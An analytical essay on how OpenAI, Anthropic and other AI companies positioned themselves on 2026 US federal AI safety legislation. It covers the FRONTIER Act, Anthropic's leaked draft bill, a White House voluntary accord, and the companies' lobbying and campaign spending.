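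OpenAI said it changed its mind on some state bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI endorsed four California bills and that Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day. OpenAI's support for those two therefore came too late to have much influence.

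On September 15, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of FRONTIER. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* identifies one part, the requirement for independent audits of the largest developers. This conditional support should not count as an endorsement of the emergency orders, daily fines, licensing of verifiers or preemption clause. It is also unclear whether "audits" means the yearly compliance audits, the adequacy assessments or both.

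According to CBS News, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Sam Altman had also called for independent audits in his 2023 testimony, as had OpenAI in its June blueprint, but no bill was pending when Altman testified.

A month earlier, OpenAI had opposed independent evaluations in Massachusetts. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company has said highly technical reviews belong with federal experts. It made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, so the two positions may be consistent. But FRONTIER would also cancel the Illinois audits and block the Massachusetts evaluations, which gives OpenAI another reason to prefer it. The company could show which reason mattered more by saying whether it would support federal audits without preemption.

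The Next Web also argues that OpenAI's proposals describe what large laboratories already do and would burden smaller firms. The first point is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's support as a sacrifice. The concern about smaller firms is a weak objection to FRONTIER, because its audit duty applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Google, Meta and xAI have said much less publicly about FRONTIER than OpenAI has. Anthropic's preferences are easier to study because it wrote its own bill.

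### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

In June, Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation. The company asked for mandatory testing, at least one qualified independent evaluator, a strong security program, and penalties linked to a developer's global revenue (Quartz, 2026). It also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Anthropic said Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Reuters, via the Miami Herald).

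On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the text never names Anthropic. The company did confirm that it was circulating the draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

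Unlike an endorsement, a draft shows which clauses a company chose when it could write its own. Anthropic's draft was also private, so the company had less reason to write it for public approval. It is the closest thing in the AI debate to the Philip Morris files, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic requested those clauses.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
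| Who approves evaluators? | Commerce licenses those that judge adequacy | Evaluators certify themselves and register |
| How often do they report? | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who can halt a model? | The secretary of commerce | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| Can a regulator update the standards? | Yes | No |
| What happens to state laws? | Preempted in three areas | Preempted in similar areas, with limits on states' power to suspend a model |

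The draft was stronger than FRONTIER in a few respects. Its computing threshold was ten times lower, so it would have covered more models. Hashim, who called the draft much weaker overall, credited its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors.

The critics' first objection was about the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is a real danger when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. FRONTIER gives verifiers a reason to refuse clients who want an easy review, because they could lose their licenses. But it doesn't remove the danger completely, because verifiers would still compete for clients and the yearly compliance auditors wouldn't need licenses.

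The second objection was that the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. To stop one, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator.

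Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had helped sponsor SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the judge would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but that the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. If, hypothetically, halting a model for 45 days cost $450 million and leaving it running carried a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss from leaving it running would be $5 billion, about 11 times the cost of halting it. A judge who had already found an imminent catastrophic risk would probably consider that loss anyway, but a bill about catastrophes should explicitly require it.

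Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is now, because the draft limited what state courts and legislatures could do. If he is right, it would weaken existing law on this point, even though it created a new federal procedure.

Anthropic had a reason to distrust officials, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models for over two weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Requiring officials to convince a judge before restricting a model would protect developers against political decisions, but it would also leave a dangerous model available while the judge decided. Under FRONTIER, an order would take effect before a court reviewed it, so a developer could lose up to 45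 days of sales to a mistaken order.

### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He defended a meaningful role for the courts but agreed that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

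He promised to change the preemption language so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't limit regulation.

That last explanation again makes it hard to infer a company's preferences, since a draft may reflect what the company thinks Congress will accept. But a company that wanted a strict law and expected to compromise would normally start with a strict proposal. Mowshowitz similarly argued that by circulating this text, Anthropic showed it could accept a compromise he considered unacceptable. He also rejected Cimino's comparison with emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

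Anthropic's accounts of the draft have changed. In October, a spokesperson said the draft represented the company's published proposals and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On December 7, chief executive Dario Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Both accounts could be honest, but for judging what Anthropic asked Congress for, the text its lobbyists handed over matters more than whether Amodei had read it.

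Anthropic's draft is also hard to reconcile with its support for the Massachusetts proposal. The draft would have replaced about three evaluations a year with about two, by evaluators who certify themselves. Anthropic has said since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard should override state safety laws, and a federal power to halt models could justify some concessions. Still, its position in Massachusetts alone would have suggested a stricter draft.

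I think the critics were right that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because of its provisions on evaluators and court procedure. Whether it was weaker than having no federal law depends on how effective the evaluations would be and what the states would otherwise do. The draft shows that a company with a record of supporting strict state laws may ask for something milder when it writes the text, especially on powers the government has already used against it. It doesn't show that Anthropic's support for other bills was insincere.

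Anthropic continues to press for federal rules. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote on December 1 that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside the company. The revised text should be better evidence than his appeals, because readers can compare it with the clauses criticized in October.

### The White House accord

Companies have been more willing to accept federal terms that aren't law. On September 29, the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump. The administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

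According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

OpenAI also supported outside auditors in FRONTIER, and the trade associations fought them in Illinois. Under FRONTIER, a large developer without an outside auditor could be fined $1 million a day. The accord sets no comparable legal penalty for missing its deadline, though breaking a promise to the president may hurt a company in other ways.

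Google and Meta's participation is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept the same duty in a statute. Even companies that disliked the accord had reasons to sign, because refusing could have hurt their business. The government buys AI systems, controls exports and had already forced one developer to withdraw its models. The large number of participants may be due to weak terms, pressure from the White House, or both.

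The accord could also make a company's later support for a law requiring an auditor weaker evidence that it accepts new burdens, because the law will cost the company less once it has hired one. The law might still be valuable, since it would stop the company from dismissing the auditor when the White House loses interest.

### Comparing statements with spending

Lobbying spending is harder to fake than public support, but it is also harder to connect to a particular bill. In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying, and Meta reported more than $26 million. These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, including subjects such as copyright and children's safety, so Meta's higher spending isn't a measure of how strongly it opposed AI safety laws.

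Campaign spending is larger than lobbying spending and favors one side more clearly. Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman help fund, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million that year, about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying. The group chose Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

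Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI has distanced itself from the group, so it would be wrong to count the money as OpenAI's. The donation is still relevant because a company's president has influence over its policies. He made it well before OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules in September 2026, so his later donations would be better evidence of whether the people who run OpenAI have changed their positions along with its statements.

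In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised, but more than six times Anthropic's 2025 lobbying budget. Given this spending, Anthropic's endorsements are unlikely to reflect indifference to AI regulation. The donation doesn't show how strict a law the company wants, because friendly legislators could help it get either a strict law or one written to suit it.

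The donation also seems to conflict with the draft bill. Anthropic said Public First Action would oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. According to critics, Anthropic then offered Congress preemption without safeguards strong enough to justify it. Anthropic disagrees about the safeguards, and the amount it donated doesn't establish who is right.

Lobbying disclosures for the second half of 2026 should show which companies lobbied on FRONTIER, but may not show whether a company was asking for the audits or the preemption.
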